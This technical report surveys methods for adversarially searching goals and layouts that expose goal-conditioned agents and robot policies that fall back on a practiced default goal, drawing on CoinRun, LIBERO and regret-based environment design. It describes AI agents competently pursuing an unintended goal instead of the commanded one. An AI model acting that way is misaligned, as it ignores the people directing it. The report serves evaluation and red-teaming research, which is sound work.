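# Adversarial search for goals and environments in which goal-conditioned agents fall back on a default goal

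## What default-goal collapse is and why ordinary tests miss it

A goal-conditioned agent is a machine-learning system that receives a goal along with its observations and should act to reach that goal. One trained system can then serve many purposes, such as a robot arm that shelves a plate or a bowl depending on the instruction. The agent's decision rule, called its policy, is written π(a | o, g), the probability of taking action a given an observation o and a goal g. The goal may be a target position, an image of the desired end state, or a sentence.

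An agent is placed in a maze that holds a red ball, a blue key and a green box. At the start of each run it receives the name of one object, and it earns a reward of 1 if it reaches that object. Here o is the map of the maze, g is the name, and a is a step in one of four directions. If training has worked, changing g from "ball" to "key" in the same maze changes the route. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Under three common ways of scoring goal-reaching, a good policy is one whose future path depends strongly on the commanded goal.

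Now suppose that the command in training was "ball" in 95 runs out of 100. The agent may learn a policy that responds closely to the maze but hardly at all to the command. When the command is "key", it takes a short, direct route to the ball. The ball is then its default goal, meaning a goal, usually one that was frequent in training, that the agent pursues when it does not act on the goal it received. Default-goal collapse is competent pursuit of the default goal instead of the commanded one. "Pursue" describes only behavior here. Similarly, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) treats behavior as consistent with a goal if an observer can view it as performing that task well, whether or not the system contains any representation of the goal.

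An agent that circles in a dead end when the command is "key" has a different defect, a capability failure. It neither reaches the commanded goal nor competently pursues another. Shah and colleagues produced both defects in one system, an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visits the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skillfully followed that bot past the obstacles and collected one penalty after another. An agent that stands still in this environment usually scores 0 or 1, so here the competent failure was the worse of the two. To count a failure as competent pursuit of the wrong goal, Shah and colleagues also require that the agent be able to reach the intended goal, at least after brief further tuning.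 This matters for testing because if the key lies behind a door that the agent never learned to open, its trip to the ball is weak evidence that it disregards commands.

"Default-goal collapse" is this report's own term, and papers describe the same or closely related behavior under several other names. Two of these papers study vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that map camera images and a written instruction to movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses "counterfactual failures" for cases in which the robot carries out the task it practiced in a scene, whatever the instruction. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (Chen, Hou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "instruction-action binding" and calls a run "retrieval-like" if it matches a familiar demonstration. Of its 381 probes, 69% were retrieval-like, while 4% broke down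 without any coherent movement. A changed instruction often led the robot to do a third task, which it knew from training but nobody had requested. The default goal can therefore vary with the command, so a tester may find several.

### CoinRun

The best-known demonstration of the idea involves an agent with no goal input. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts at the left edge of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated 100,000 of these levels so that the agent had to learn general skills instead of memorizing a few routes. The researchers then put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still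 cleared obstacles skillfully, but it generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

Identifying a default goal takes an experiment that separates the candidates. "Reach the end", "reach the wall" and "move right" all fit the recordings, so Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the character can pass through. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the character went through it and kept going, which favors "move right". The critic, the part of the agent that estimates future reward, gave its highest values just before the wall, so the critic and the part that chooses actions had learned different substitutes for the coin.

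The paper also proposes a formal test to distinguish this failure, which it calls goal misgeneralization, from a loss of capability. The test computes how probable a recorded path would be if a goal-seeking agent had produced it, averaged over the goals the agent might have had, and how probable it would be if some fixed, unoptimized rule had produced it. A path counts as goal misgeneralization if its reward is low and it is more probable under the goal-seeking account. In a small gridworld, the method assigned a probability of 0.9999 to goal-seeking for paths that led to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. Scripts, not trained agents, generated those paths, and Langosco and colleagues concede that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

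### When the goal is an input

CoinRun has one fixed goal, which the agent never receives as an input. Only the reward identifies the coin as the goal, and in training the reward fits "coin" and "right" equally well. This ambiguity can remain even in a goal-conditioned agent, which receives the goal as an input in every run, because training can leave the policy with little incentive to use that input.

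Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) explain in *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* that a policy comes to depend on the goal only if the goal adds information about the right action beyond what the current state provides. They measure this by the conditional mutual information I(A; G | S), which is zero when knowing the goal as well as the state does not change which action to expect. If every training maze with a red door came with the command "ball", the door would determine the route and the command would be redundant. LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, comes close to this. According to Chen and colleagues, the scene alone nearly identifies the task in most of its suites, so a policy can fit the demonstrations without connecting the instruction to the scene.

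For one family of reinforcement-learning objectives, Zhou and colleagues derive a bound:

E[D(π\*, β)²] ≤ E[Δ²] / (8α²) + I(A; G | S)

Here π\* is the policy that training aims at, and β is the behavior in the data at each state, ignoring the goal. D is the total variation distance between the two. Δ is the gap in estimated value between the best and worst actions for the given goal, and a larger α makes those values influence the policy less. Both terms on the right shrink as training goals become more distant, because a single step matters less to reaching a distant goal and many different first steps can lead to it. When both terms are near zero, π\* must be close to β.

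Their experiments support this. They held the difficulty of the test constant by giving policies nearby subgoals from a perfect planner, and varied only how distant the training goals were. As the training goals grew more distant, policies trained by imitation became much worse at reaching nearby goals, and their actions became less sensitive to the goal and more sensitive to the state. Policies trained with rewards were less affected. But Zhou and colleagues did not measure where the failing agents went, so their results don't show that agents that ignore the goal competently pursue a single default goal instead. That is plausible only where most of the training data from a given state leads to the same place.

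### Why ordinary tests miss it

An ordinary test draws its goals and layouts in much the same way as training did and reports the share of successes. The maze agent that always heads for the ball passes at least 95% of such a test, because 95% of the commands are "ball". If a tester drew the three objects equally often, success would drop to about a third and the tester would notice the problem at once. This is harder to do for a robot that accepts any English sentence in any kitchen, because there is no obvious list to draw from evenly and most readily available layouts will resemble those in training.

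*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalizes this for agents with a fixed true goal and a rival "proxy" goal, which corresponds to the default goal. A layout is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return on the true goal. In the paper's example, a mouse is in a maze where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese produce the same run unless the cheese is somewhere else.

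The definition does not cover commanded goals, but it carries over if applied to a test, meaning a commanded goal together with a layout. In a distinguishing test, pursuing the default goal gives a clearly worse result on the commanded goal. A test can fall short of this in two ways. The commanded goal may be the default goal, or the commanded object may lie where the default behavior leads anyway, as when the key sits in the corridor on the way to the ball.

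A theorem in the same paper shows how little such cases affect an average. Let returns run from 0 to 1, and let α now be the share of training layouts that are distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere then loses at most α in average return, so if α is no larger than ε, training that stops within ε of the best average may stop at that policy. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and in CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that random coin positions in just 2% of training levels made the failure much rarer. But the same arithmetic applies to a test set. If one test in a thousand is distinguishing, total collapse lowers the agent's average score by at most 0.001, and a tester needs about a thousand random runs to expect to meet one such case.

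Changing the layouts does not always expose the failure either, because a collapsed agent can succeed by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) ran a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A rule that only moves or jumps to the right got the coin in 55.50%. Their paper promotes a company's own remedy, but this comparison does not depend on the remedy. Similarly, Shah and colleagues' CoinRun agent earned nearly the same reward when they made the coin invisible.

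The most direct check for robot policies is to remove the instruction. Fang and colleagues did this on LIBERO, and the most extreme of their three models still completed 69.1% of the tasks, compared with 97.1% with instructions. In the one suite where all tasks share a single scene and only the instructions distinguish them, the same model's success rate without instructions fell to 10.0%. Success on a benchmark that a robot can largely pass without instructions is poor evidence that the robot follows them. Success rates also don't separate the causes of failure. Zhou and colleagues note that standard goal-reaching benchmarks make it virtually impossible to tell whether an agent failed because the task was hard or because it made weak use of the goal.

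### The tester's task

Since random testing seldom lands on the informative cases, a tester can look for them on purpose. The work has a natural order.

1. Define the space of tests. In the maze, this means deciding which objects may be commanded and how far the walls and objects may move, while the commanded object stays within reach.
2. Choose a score that is high when the agent goes to the ball in place of the key, and not merely when it gets lost.
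3. Search. An adversary, which is a procedure that proposes tests in order to make the agent do badly, runs the agent on each proposal and uses the scores to make the next proposals worse for it.
4. Check the finds. Was the key reachable, can this agent reach it, and does the agent go to the ball again on a second run?
5. Estimate how often tests like these would come up in use.

The evidence for these steps comes from separate lines of work, and combining them takes some inference. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary to search automatically for layouts on which an agent falls far short of the best possible return, but they do this as part of training and keep the true goal fixed. Fang and Chen, with their colleagues, study commanded goals that robots fail to follow, but they choose the instructions and scenes deliberately rather than searching for the worst ones.

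The last step, judging whether a failure found by search indicates how the agent will behave in use, is the hardest, because the search succeeds by finding unusual tests. In their theory, Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that the share of distinguishing layouts rises from α in training to a large value β in deployment. Finding one maze in which the agent fetches the ball when the command is "key" shows that such mazes exist, but not how often users will meet them. The agent is unfit for its job if users meet them one time in ten, but the failure may not matter if they meet them one time in a billion.

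## Deciding which goals and layouts the search may propose

A search can find only the tests it can propose, so the tester first describes each test by its adjustable values, the commanded goal g and the values θ that fix the layout. In the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, θ specifies which cells of a 13 × 13 grid are walls, where the mouse starts and where the cheese is. The grid alone allows more than 10⁵⁰ wall patterns.

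Robot tests involve more kinds of values. *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 25 numbers to describe a simulated tabletop scene. They set the positions of the objects, camera and lamp, the direction the camera points, and the colors of the background and reflections. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) varies the shapes of the objects.

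Goals are easiest to vary when they are positions, because a position adds only two or three numbers to the search. An object name comes from a short list, and a goal image must show a state the agent can reach. For written instructions, a tester can work out which tasks a scene permits and write an instruction for each. Zhao and colleagues keep the instruction fixed and vary only the scene. Their search can reveal a robot that fails when the bowl moves, but not one that still fetches the bowl when the instruction changes to "plate".

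### Two conditions for a useful test

A test can expose default-goal collapse only if the agent could achieve the commanded goal and the default goal calls for different behavior.

The definitions of distinguishing layouts by Abdel Sadek and colleagues make the second condition exact. To put them in symbols, let R be the reward for the true goal, which in a test is the commanded one, and R̃ the reward for the default goal. V^R(π; θ) is the average return of policy π in layout θ when R supplies the rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A layout is non-distinguishing if

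argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ)

The left side is the set of all best ways to pursue the default goal, and the right side is the set of all best ways to pursue the commanded one. A layout is C-distinguishing if

argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊄ arg-C-max_π V^R(π; θ)

Here arg-C-max is the set of policies whose return is within C of the maximum, and at least one optimal policy for the default goal is not in this set.

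The constant C sets how large the loss from collapse must be for a layout to count as distinguishing. With C = 0, every layout is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. A larger C leaves some layouts in neither group, because pursuing the default goal there causes some loss but never more than C. For testing, it makes sense to set C above the ordinary variation between runs, since a smaller loss would be hard to tell from chance.

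### A worked example

In this maze the agent starts at S, the ball is at B, and # marks a wall.

```
     a  b  c  d  e
1    S  .  .  .  B
2    .  #  #  #  #
3    .  .  .  #  .
```

The command is "key". The agent moves one cell per step for 20 steps, and touching an object does not end the run. If it first touches the key after d steps, it earns 0.9^(d−1). The best return in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' cheese mazes has the same form. C is 0.75.

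| Cell of the key | Steps to reach it | Best possible return | Return if the agent walks to the ball and stays | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b1, c1 or d1 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 0.9 or 0.81 | the same | non-distinguishing |
| a2, a3 or b3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 0.9 or 0.81 | 0 | distinguishing |
| c3 | 4 | 0.73 | 0 | distinguishing if C = 0, in between if C = 0.75 |
| e3 | no route | 0 | 0 | impossible |

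Formally, e3 is also non-distinguishing, because every policy earns 0 there and is therefore optimal, including those that go to the ball. The definition thus already excludes impossible tests from the distinguishing group.

Cell c3 is excluded only because it is far away, although going to the ball is as clear a mistake there as at b3. This is a side effect of the steep discount. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.999, so a key 100 steps away is still worth about 0.91 and distance hardly affects the class.

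The rule for ending a run also affects which layouts qualify. The paper's full term is "possibly" distinguishing, because only some of the best ball-seekers have to fail. In the maze above, an agent could reach the ball, wander back and touch the key at a2 by accident. Ending the run at the first object prevents this, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues do so in a maze where the mouse should take the cheese but may prefer a dish. But under this rule, a key at c1 blocks the only way to the ball. No policy can then reach the ball, so all policies are equally good at pursuing it, even one that never moves, and the layout counts as distinguishing. Yet an agent that heads for the ball walks into the key and passes. A search for collapse should therefore also require a route to the default goal that avoids the commanded one.

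Layouts are harder to classify in more complex tasks. In another of the paper's mazes, the mouse collects keys and spends them to open chests, and an agent with the rival goal values the keys for their own sake. Layouts with 10 keys and 3 chests are mostly distinguishing, because an agent with the rival goal makes long detours to collect keys. But if all the keys lie on the shortest route through the chests, it makes no detours. Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify these layouts by the number of keys and chests, which takes little computation but is sometimes wrong.

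### Changes that leave the right action alone

Robot testers usually start from a situation the robot has practiced and change something in it. Chen and colleagues sort these changes by whether they alter the action the task requires. Let a\*(s, ℓ) be the required action for scene s and instruction ℓ, ignoring small differences in execution. A change to s′ and ℓ′ is a nuisance change if a\*(s′, ℓ′) = a\*(s, ℓ), and a counterfactual change otherwise. For example, rewording the instruction is a nuisance change, while swapping the positions of two objects or naming a different object is a counterfactual change.

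The two kinds of change give very different results. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, a vision-language-action model from the company Physical Intelligence, with 500 runs per condition. On the suite whose tasks differ in which object to pick up, the model succeeded in 98.6% of unchanged runs, 99.0% of runs with a reworded instruction and 94.4% of runs where the objects looked different. Success fell to 18.2% when objects swapped places and 11.0% when the instruction named a new target.

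Only counterfactual changes can expose collapse onto the practiced task. If the agent has practiced "ball" in the maze and the tester repaints the walls, going to the ball is still correct, so an agent that ignores the command passes. If it fails, the paint has confused it, which is a different defect. An agent with several default goals is a partial exception, since rewording the command might send it to another familiar task. The test exposes that failure only because the other task requires a different action, so it still distinguishes following the command from falling back on that default.

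The counterfactual change that exposes a collapsed agent depends on what the agent defaults to. If it always heads for the ball, the tester has to change the command. If it always heads for cell e1, where the ball used to be, the tester can keep the command and move the ball to a3. A search that varies only commands or only positions would miss some collapsed agents.

The size of a change matters too. When Chen and colleagues moved the target object by 10 cm, the robot adjusted and picked it up in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object, the robot kept to its practiced choice in 25 of 30 runs. A small shift changes the arm's path but not the choice of object, so success after a small shift is no evidence that the robot would follow a new command.

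Many existing robustness tests tend to use nuisance changes. LIBERO-Plus, an extension of the LIBERO robot tasks, varies object layout, camera viewpoint, the robot's starting state, instruction wording, lighting, background textures and sensor noise (*APT*, 2026). According to *VLA-Δ* (2026), these changes preserve the tasks' goals. High scores on LIBERO-Plus are therefore weak evidence that an agent doesn't fall back on a default goal, and a search over the same seven settings would mostly find problems with perception and movement.

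### Showing that the commanded goal is achievable

In a maze, a shortest-path algorithm can determine whether the agent can reach the key. Feasibility is harder to check in robot scenes. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) automatically checks that the objects in its 8,000 test cases are stable, properly supported, visible and within the workspace. These checks catch broken scenes, but they don't show that a robot can complete the task in every case, and the human audit of feasibility is incomplete.

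Completing a task is better evidence that it is possible. Chen and colleagues wrote a script that reads the target from the instruction and picks it up using the objects' exact positions. The script succeeded in 90 of 100 runs on the tests where π0.5 had a success rate of 11.0%, so impossible tests cannot explain most of the model's failures.

The script also checked that the right instruction reached the robot. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the benchmark that supplied these tests, reported that models with over 90% success on LIBERO fell to 0.0% under its changes. Chen and colleagues found that its released code read instructions from file names, so when a test changed the instruction, the robot still received the old one while the scorer checked the new task. A robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. Success remained low after the correction, but zeros from the original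 code on tests with changed instructions are not reliable evidence of collapse.

Zhao and colleagues test whether a proposed scene is feasible by running the robot in it four times. A scene scores 0 if all four runs fail, which steers their search toward scenes that are hard but feasible. This suits them because they want successful runs to train on. A search for collapse would lose its strongest examples under this rule, because an agent that always fetches the ball fails every time the command is "key". Such a search needs another way to prove that the key is within reach, such as a planner, a second agent or a person.

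The agent must also be able to see which action is right. Chen and colleagues made extra training scenes by mirroring tabletops front to back, which reversed the required reach but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the camera image. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 94% to 24% after training on these scenes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain that if two layouts look alike to the agent but require different actions, no single policy can do well in both. A search that is allowed to move the camera could find such pairs and report them as failures of the agent.

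### Narrow or wide

If the space is narrow enough, testing every case can replace search. Abdel Sadek and colleagues fixed the walls and the mouse's starting cell of one maze, put the cheese in each of the 122 remaining open cells, and ran their trained agents on every version. The resulting maps showed blind spots, cheese positions where an agent failed although it handled most others. Narrow spaces also keep the failures found close to ordinary conditions, and they can still contain significant ones. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* found such failures even when it tightly limited how far objects could change shape.

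A narrow search space may contain no distinguishing tests. In their main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues let one adversary edit the walls and the mouse's starting cell but not the cheese's position, so it could copy distinguishing mazes but hardly create them. If the cheese starts in the corner, these edits leave it there.

A wider search space produces more invalid proposals and more scenes that differ in ways that don't matter. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026) notes that distinct layouts in generated factory scenes do not necessarily require different capabilities from a robot. This suggests that a search for collapse should vary the command and object positions widely, because they can change the required action, and vary lighting and color only a little, because they usually don't.

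The tester must also either constrain the search so that it makes no invalid proposals or repair them afterwards. Fang and colleagues constrain it by hand, leaving LIBERO's layouts unchanged and writing only instructions that are feasible in them. Zhao and colleagues use a program to repair proposals. If the instruction mentions the bowl next to the plate and a proposal puts the two far apart, the program moves them together with the smallest possible change.

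Constraints are easy to audit, but they exclude any valid test that their author did not foresee. Repair allows more unforeseen tests, but it can remove what made a proposal useful. For example, once the bowl is back beside the plate, the practiced movement may work again, and the test would no longer be distinguishing. The tester should therefore classify each test after repair.

### Keeping training goals out of the test

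According to *APT*, LIBERO uses the same tasks, objects and sentence template in training and evaluation. To find test instructions that a robot has not already practiced, Fang and colleagues list all feasible tasks in a scene and remove those with enough demonstrations in that scene. They caution that some of the remaining tasks may still have occurred in the much larger pretraining data. Testers can seldom check all of that data, so a held-out goal is often held out only from the last stage of training.

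Holding out too much can also make a capability failure look like collapse. If the command names an object that the robot has never handled, the robot may reach for a familiar one because it cannot recognize or grasp the new one. It is cleaner to choose a goal that the agent can reach in other scenes and command it in a scene where the agent has always practiced a different goal. In the maze, the tester would hold out the combination of "key" and this layout, but not the key itself.

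Layouts need a similar check, especially if developers have added training scenes to fix the problem. Chen and colleagues added such scenes, then measured the average distance between the objects' positions in each swapped test scene and their positions in the nearest added scene for the same task. The smallest average was 6.4 cm, more than the usual variation between scenes of one task, so success on the swapped scenes could not have come from training on near copies.

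### Corrupted observations

An adversary can also attack an agent without changing the test. In *ReRoGCRL*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2023) slightly alter the state and goal that a goal-conditioned agent receives. The altered state must stay within ε_s of the real one, and the altered goal within ε_g. The attack looks for the alteration within these limits that most disturbs the network's internal encoding of the pair. The environment still runs on the true state, and the reward still depends on the true goal.

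Such an attack measures sensitivity to input errors, such as those from a faulty sensor. It leaves the commanded goal and the walls unchanged, so a non-distinguishing test remains non-distinguishing. The results can also be misleading, because an agent that ignores its goal input is unaffected by changes to it. The completely collapsed maze agent would therefore look perfectly robust to attacks on the goal.

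## Choosing the score that the search maximizes

The search scores the agent's result on each proposed test and uses that score to choose what to propose next. The score could be the failure rate or the lowest return. Researchers in environment design favor regret, which is how far the agent's return falls short of the best possible return. A search for default-goal collapse could also multiply regret by how often the agent arrives at the default goal. This product is not a published method, but it illustrates what the other scores leave out, which is whether the agent went to the default goal.

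### Four scores on four tests

Suppose the maze agent receives the command "key" on four tests. A run ends when the agent first touches an object, and it earns 1 if that object is the key and 0 otherwise. A reference solver, such as a planner, attempts the same tests.

- In test A, walls enclose the starting cell.
- In test B, the key lies at the end of winding corridors, and the agent usually gets lost.
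- In test C, the key is close by, but the agent usually goes to the ball.
- In test D, the agent takes the key almost every time.

| Test | Solver's return | Agent's return | Share of agent's runs ending at the ball | Failure rate | Regret | Regret × share at the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | **1** | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.9 | **0.8** | 0.04 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.75 | **0.56** |
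| D | 1 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

A search that maximizes the failure rate ends at test A, which no agent could pass. A search for the lowest return ends there too, because every run earns 0 or 1. The two scores differ when the reward can take values in between. If each extra step multiplies the reward by 0.9, as in the earlier maze, an agent that takes the shortest path to a key 30 steps away earns only about 0.05. A search for low returns would keep this test even though the agent made no mistake.

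In unsupervised environment design, an adversary keeps choosing layouts for the agent to train in. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) found in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* that an adversary trained only to lower the agent's return built mazes with unreachable goals. In a second experiment, the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once it could apply enough force to make the task impossible, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

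Regret is the best achievable return on a test minus the agent's return. With V(π; θ) for the average return, as before,

Regret(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

Test A now scores 0, because the solver also fails. But test B scores slightly higher than test C, because regret measures only how much return the agent missed, and an agent can miss as much by getting lost in a corridor as by walking to the ball.

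Multiplying regret by the share of runs that end at the ball puts test C far ahead, at 0.56 against 0.04. Neither factor is enough on its own. If the command were "ball", every run of a collapsed agent would correctly end at the ball. If walls enclosed only the key, the agent would also go to the ball, but no agent could have obeyed the command. Regret is 0 in both cases, so the product is too. Adding the two numbers instead would give each of these harmless tests a score of 1, higher than test B's 0.85.

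### How the reward scale affects regret

Even exact regret can rank tests badly if the reward mixes success with speed. A theorem by Dennis and colleagues includes a condition that prevents this. If successful runs earn between S_min and S_max and failed runs earn between F_min and F_max, both ranges must be narrower than the gap S_min − F_max. Failing a solvable test then always gives a regret of at least S_min − F_max, while a slow success or a poor run on an impossible test gives less.

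The theorem, which concerns training, states that if some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, then a policy that minimizes its worst regret does too. The condition is just as useful for testing because it ranks every failure on a solvable test above every other outcome.

The reward in the maze experiments of Dennis and colleagues does not meet this condition. An agent that reaches the goal at step M of at most T earns 1 − 0.9 · M/T, and an agent that fails earns 0. Successes therefore earn anywhere from 0.1 to nearly 1, and the slowest earns only 0.1 more than a failure. With T = 250, an agent that takes 240 steps to reach a key 10 steps away has a regret of 0.83. An agent that goes to the ball when the key is 100 steps away has a regret of 0.64, so the search selects the slow agent over the one that went to the wrong object. A tester can avoid this by giving 1 for success and 0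 for failure, as in the table, or by discounting only slightly.

### Estimating regret when the best return is unknown

The best return in the table comes from the solver. In most environments it is unknown and has to be estimated. Errors in these estimates matter more here than in ordinary training, because several of them are largest when an agent has collapsed completely.

**A second agent.** Dennis and colleagues call their method PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design. The protagonist is the agent of interest, π_P. The antagonist, π_A, is a second agent that plays the same layouts, and the estimate is

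Regret ≈ V(π_A; θ) − V(π_P; θ)

The adversary's reward is this difference, so it gets nothing from an impossible maze, where both agents fail. It gets the most from mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist does not. If the agents are also rewarded for speed, the adversary does best with the easiest such maze, because the antagonist's reward is higher there. This helps in finding collapse, because a short route to the key leaves fewer other explanations for the agent's failure.

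The resulting mazes grew harder but stayed solvable. After training on them, agents solved 40% of trials in a hand-designed labyrinth and 18% in a hand-designed maze. Agents trained against the adversary that only lowered returns solved 10% of trials in the labyrinth and none in the maze, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither. Dennis and colleagues studied training and did not look for default goals. A tester looking for them would keep π_P fixed and train only the adversary and the antagonist.

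The estimated regret is too low whenever the antagonist does worse than the best policy. In a search for collapse, the worst case is an antagonist that falls back on the same default goal as the agent. If both learned from data in which 95% of the commands were "ball", both will go to the ball in test C, and the estimated regret drops from 0.75 to about 0. The antagonist therefore needs different training, for example with all three objects commanded equally often.

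The estimate can also be too high. To reduce noise, Dennis and colleagues compare the antagonist's best run with the protagonist's average run. This is sound in a maze without randomness, because one successful run proves that success is possible. But if a robot's gripper slips half the time whatever the policy does, two equally good policies with four runs each would have an expected regret estimate of 0.94 − 0.5 = 0.44, although neither could improve.

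**The best return so far.** A tester can do without a second agent by remembering the highest return R_max that anyone has achieved on a layout. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) uses this in an estimator called Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC:

Regret ≈ (1/T) Σ_t (R_max − V̂(s_t))

V̂(s_t) is the agent's learned prediction at step t of its remaining return, and T is the length of the run. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a simpler version, R_max minus the average return of the agent's latest runs.

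The simpler version works fairly well for a partly collapsed agent. In test C the agent reaches the key in 20% of its runs, so at least one of ten runs has an 89% chance of succeeding. If one does, R_max is 1 and the estimate is about 0.8, against a true regret of 0.75. If the agent goes to the ball every time, however, R_max and the estimate are both 0, as in the impossible test A. During training, an earlier version of the agent may have reached the key and left a record of it. For a finished agent, earlier versions are available only if the tester saved them.

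A single lucky run can also inflate this estimate by permanently raising R_max. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that misestimated regret can draw the search toward tasks the agent fails only through randomness.

**Value predictions.** Other estimators use the agent's predictions in place of a record. Positive value loss, also from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, is

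(1/T) Σ_t max(0, Σ_{k≥t} (γλ)^{k−t} δ_k), with δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t)

Here r_t is the reward at step t, γ is the discount factor, λ sets how much later steps count, and δ_t is the prediction error at step t, which is positive if things went better than predicted. The outer maximum discards results that are worse than predicted. Suppose the agent approaches the ball under the command "key" while its prediction is 0.9, because that route has nearly always earned the reward. The run earns 0, the prediction error is −0.9, and the score ignores it. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, make the general point that difficult levels tend to produce results below expectation, which this score does not count.

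Their alternative, Maximised Negative Advantage, counts the disappointments. It rests on a lower bound that holds in an environment without randomness if V is the true value of the agent's policy:

Regret ≥ max_k [Σ_{i<k} γ^i r_i + γ^k V(s_k)] − V(s_0)

The reasoning is that if the agent at some point reached a position worth more than its starting position, a better policy could have gone there on purpose. For a completely collapsed agent, though, the bound is 0 and therefore uninformative. Even beside the key, this agent would turn around and walk to the ball, so the true value of its policy is 0 everywhere.

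In practice V̂ is a learned prediction and may be wrong, as in CoinRun, where it peaked just before the wall. If it wrongly peaked near the ball, the collapsed run would get the high score the tester wants, but only because the prediction was wrong. Mead and colleagues warn that such overestimates can also give unsolvable levels high scores. A robot policy trained purely by imitation usually makes no value predictions, so a tester cannot apply these estimators to it.

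*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) found direct evidence that such estimates stray from regret. The study collected 2,500 levels of a robot-navigation simulator, spread evenly across agent success rates from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with success rate, so it tended to favor levels the agent could already solve. Positive value loss also gave high scores to many solved levels. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent predicted values poorly because it saw only part of its surroundings. True regret worked well as a score in settings where they could compute it.

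Another proposed score is p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It is highest for levels that the agent solves half the time, which makes sense for training. On the four tests it ranks C first, with 0.16 against 0.09 for B, but C would score 0 if the agent never reached the key.

In a maze, an exact solver can find the shortest path to the key, and the length of that path gives the best possible return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues subtract the agent's average return from this value. For a robot, a script with access to the objects' exact positions, like the one Chen and colleagues wrote, can be used instead. The script's success rate is only a lower bound on what is possible, so its 90% success rate, compared with the model's 11%, implies an average regret of roughly 0.79 or more.

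A solver of this kind has information that the agent may lack. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes a corridor that ends in a fork. The goal is in one arm, and the agent can't see which. The correct arm earns 1 and the wrong one −1. A solver given the layout always earns 1, while the agent can only guess and averages 0. The agent's regret is therefore 1 however well it was trained. In the paper's ordinary mazes, regret never exceeds 0.9, so a search that maximizes regret would keep selecting the fork.

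Multiplying the score by arrivals would not help, because an agent that always turns left looks the same as one that has collapsed onto the left arm. The solver should receive only the agent's inputs, and the comparison should average over layouts that look the same to both. This is harder to implement than a shortest-path program, so it may be simpler to exclude tests in which the agent cannot see the commanded object.

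All of these scores are also unreliable when each test has only a few runs. An agent that succeeds half the time will fail four runs in a row on one test in 16, or about 625 of 10,000 tests, and the search would rank those tests first. Rutherford and colleagues face the same problem when they measure an agent's performance on its worst levels. They run the agent 10 times on each of 10,000 solvable levels, select the worst, and report only the results of new runs on those. A search for collapse should also score its final candidates on new runs.

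### Excluding impossible tests through the score

A tester who wants the lowest return can also keep that score and penalize the adversary for impossible tests. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, call a layout feasible if some policy can earn at least λ on it:

F^λ = {θ : max_π V(π; θ) ≥ λ}

The adversary tries to minimize the agent's return on feasible layouts. If it proposes an infeasible layout, it receives a large penalty C instead. The threshold λ should be about the lowest return that a perfect agent would get in use.

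In their simplest example, the adversary hides a bowl in one of three cabinets, and the agent decides whether to look for it without knowing where it is. The left cabinet is easy to open, the middle is harder, and the right is locked. The agent loses reward if it tries and fails. Without the penalty, the adversary favors the locked cabinet and the agent learns not to try. With a penalty of 500, the adversary moves the bowl to the middle cabinet, and the agent always looks for it.

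Lanier and colleagues also compared this score with regret, in a small grid surrounded by lava. The adversary placed a goal that the agent could not see. When it searched for low returns, it always put the goal in the lava. When it searched for high regret, it mostly chose reachable goals, but not the mixture that was hardest for the agent. Agents trained with the feasibility penalty had the best worst-case return on the reachable goals.

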